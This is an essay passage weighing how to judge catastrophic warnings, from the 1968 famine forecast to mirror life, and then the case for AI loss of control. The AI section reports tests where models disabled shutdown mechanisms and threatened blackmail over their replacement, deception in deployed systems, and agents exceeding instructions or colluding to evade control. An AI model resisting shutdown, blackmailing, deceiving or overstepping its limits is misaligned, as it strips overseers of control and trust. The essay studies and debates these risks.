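The famine forecast passed several tests because all of them relied on the same assumption about crop yields. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 1,000 bad claims go through three filters, and each filter passes 10% of bad claims. If the filters are independent, the number that pass all three is:

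1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

If the filters are fully correlated, every bad claim that passes the first also passes the second and third, so 100 bad claims get through.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 claims are unusually convincing, and each filter passes 40% of those but only 2.5% of the other 800. Each filter alone still passes 100 bad claims, but together they pass about 13, nearly all from the convincing group. Those 13 would include claims like the famine forecast, with a tidy mechanism, respectable science and learned supporters.

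Filters also reject real dangers. Suppose the 1,000 bad claims were joined by ten claims about real dangers, and each filter passed 80% of the real ones. Independent filters would admit about five of the ten and one bad claim, so most of the admitted claims would be real. Fully correlated filters would admit eight of the ten and 100 bad claims. Society would miss fewer dangers but would have to investigate 108 claims to find those eight. That might be acceptable if society did nothing more than investigate them.

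The three filters are usually far from independent. The same experts often propose the mechanism, judge whether it fits established science, and are counted among those who agree. For mirror life in December 2024, all three judgements came from one group. Later assessments have added less evidence than the same number of independent ones would, because many of them start from that group's technical report. A laboratory result adds much more, because the way bacteria respond to an antibiotic doesn't depend on what the experimenter has read. The best way to make the filters more independent is to give the weakest step to people who had no part in the original argument and have some reason to want it to fail, such as wheat breeders in the case of the famine predicted in 1968.

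### Whether the filters were chosen to fit

Anyone who proposes filters today already knows that the ozone warning was right and that Nibiru never came, so it would be surprising if their filters did badly on such famous cases. Only four of the seven claims have a clear outcome, and the filters got three of those right. Coin tosses would get at least three of the four right about 31% of the time.

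Hindsight also affects how people apply a filter. In 1968 the new wheat was already growing in India, but few people picked out that fact from the many others, including the recent droughts. A judge who now uses the wheat to fail the famine forecast on mechanism, which would raise the score to four out of four, is relying on hindsight.

Mirror life is a fairer trial of the filters in one respect, because Hansson and Hopster published their tests years before the warning. But if nobody builds a mirror bacterium, nobody will find out whether it would have been deadly. Researchers can still learn whether the claims supporting the warning are true. If immune systems turn out to recognise mirror cells easily, the filters will have let through a second false alarm.

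A proper test would need obscure warnings from old journals, with the names and dates removed, and judges who did not know how any of them had turned out. The 31 warnings Mazur reviewed could be a start. Until someone runs such a test, support for the filters comes mainly from the reasoning behind them, because the handful of cases shows only how they can go wrong.

### Loss of control over AI

Critics and defenders of the AI warning would fill in the last row of the table differently. For critics, it looks much like the row for grey goo. Landau-Taylor says that the danger of superhuman machines is an old and fairly obvious idea, and that people who fear AI have to show that such machines are coming soon and will pursue goals of their own. He finds guesses and simplifying assumptions in the arguments for this. One of his examples is a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated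 when transformative AI would arrive by comparing computers with brains. Cotra called the path she assumed "relatively unrealistic" and said she chose it because it was easier to analyse.

The critics also see no theory that could take the place of the missing steps, as chemistry did for ozone. Forecasters have instead used past events, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The surveys show that experts' estimates of the risk differ by several orders of magnitude. On the critics' reading, the warning describes a specific mechanism but has little support, and the people giving it may also be jumping from "possible" to "soon", as Ehrlich did.

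Defenders answer that the comparison with grey goo is out of date. Nobody has built an assembler, whereas AI systems that make and carry out plans are on sale. In laboratory tests in 2025, some models disabled a mechanism meant to switch them off, and others, placed in a fictional office, threatened to blackmail the person who planned to replace them. In a March 2026 brief, the UN Scientific Advisory Board defines AI deception as a system misleading others about what it knows, intends or can do, and says that evidence of it has already appeared in widely used systems. In 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and several developers also reported incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions, in some cases interfering with computers outside the test.

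This evidence supports the early steps in Carlsmith's argument. It makes it more likely that people can build capable planning systems and will want to use them, and it suggests that keeping those systems reliably within limits is hard, even for companies that are trying. This addresses part of the critics' complaint, because the evidence comes from observing real systems and anyone with access can try to repeat the experiments.

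Critics can fairly object that defenders read too much into the laboratory tests and the incidents. In the tests, researchers often arranged the situation so that misbehaving was the obvious way for the model to reach its goal, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction may simply continue the story. The incidents are harder to dismiss because nobody planned them, but the agents seem mostly to have been pursuing their assigned tasks by unapproved means. That fits Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking, though it doesn't show that a system has aims of its own that it would keep across tasks and hide from its testers.

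There is still almost no evidence about the later links. No incident caused anywhere near a trillion dollars of damage, and none shows that local failures would grow into a permanent loss of human control. In the cases that METR and the developers described, people found out what had happened and regained control. This is only mild evidence for the critics, because an incident that nobody noticed would not be in any report. The incidents also don't show whether humanity could recover after losing control for a time.

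Carlsmith's original estimates gave about 5%, and an imaginary sceptic with Robin Hanson's doubts might have said 0.08%, about sixty times less. Suppose, for illustration, that the new evidence persuades both of them that the first two steps are certain and the third is 60% likely. With their other figures unchanged, Carlsmith would reach about 15% and the sceptic about 4%. The sceptic's estimate would have risen by a much larger factor, and the remaining difference would come entirely from the fifth step, where local failures become a global one. This assumes both agree that the experiments justify 60%, which many critics would deny.

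Defenders should avoid counting the evidence twice. If AI researchers become more worried because they read about the experiments, their worry isn't a second piece of evidence. Their worry would be closer to separate evidence if they had predicted the systems would behave well, then tried to reproduce the results and changed their minds.

Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet, but fairly well-tested biology describes much of what one might do after escaping. No comparable science describes what would happen if many AI agents escaped control, even though companies have already built such agents. The laboratory tests of 2025 can't fill that gap, because they mostly examined whether a single system would misbehave. Evidence about the fifth step would have to come from studying how quickly people detect and stop escaped agents, and whether agents belonging to different owners help one another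 evade control. A long record of quick recoveries would support the critics, at least for systems no more capable than the ones in the record.
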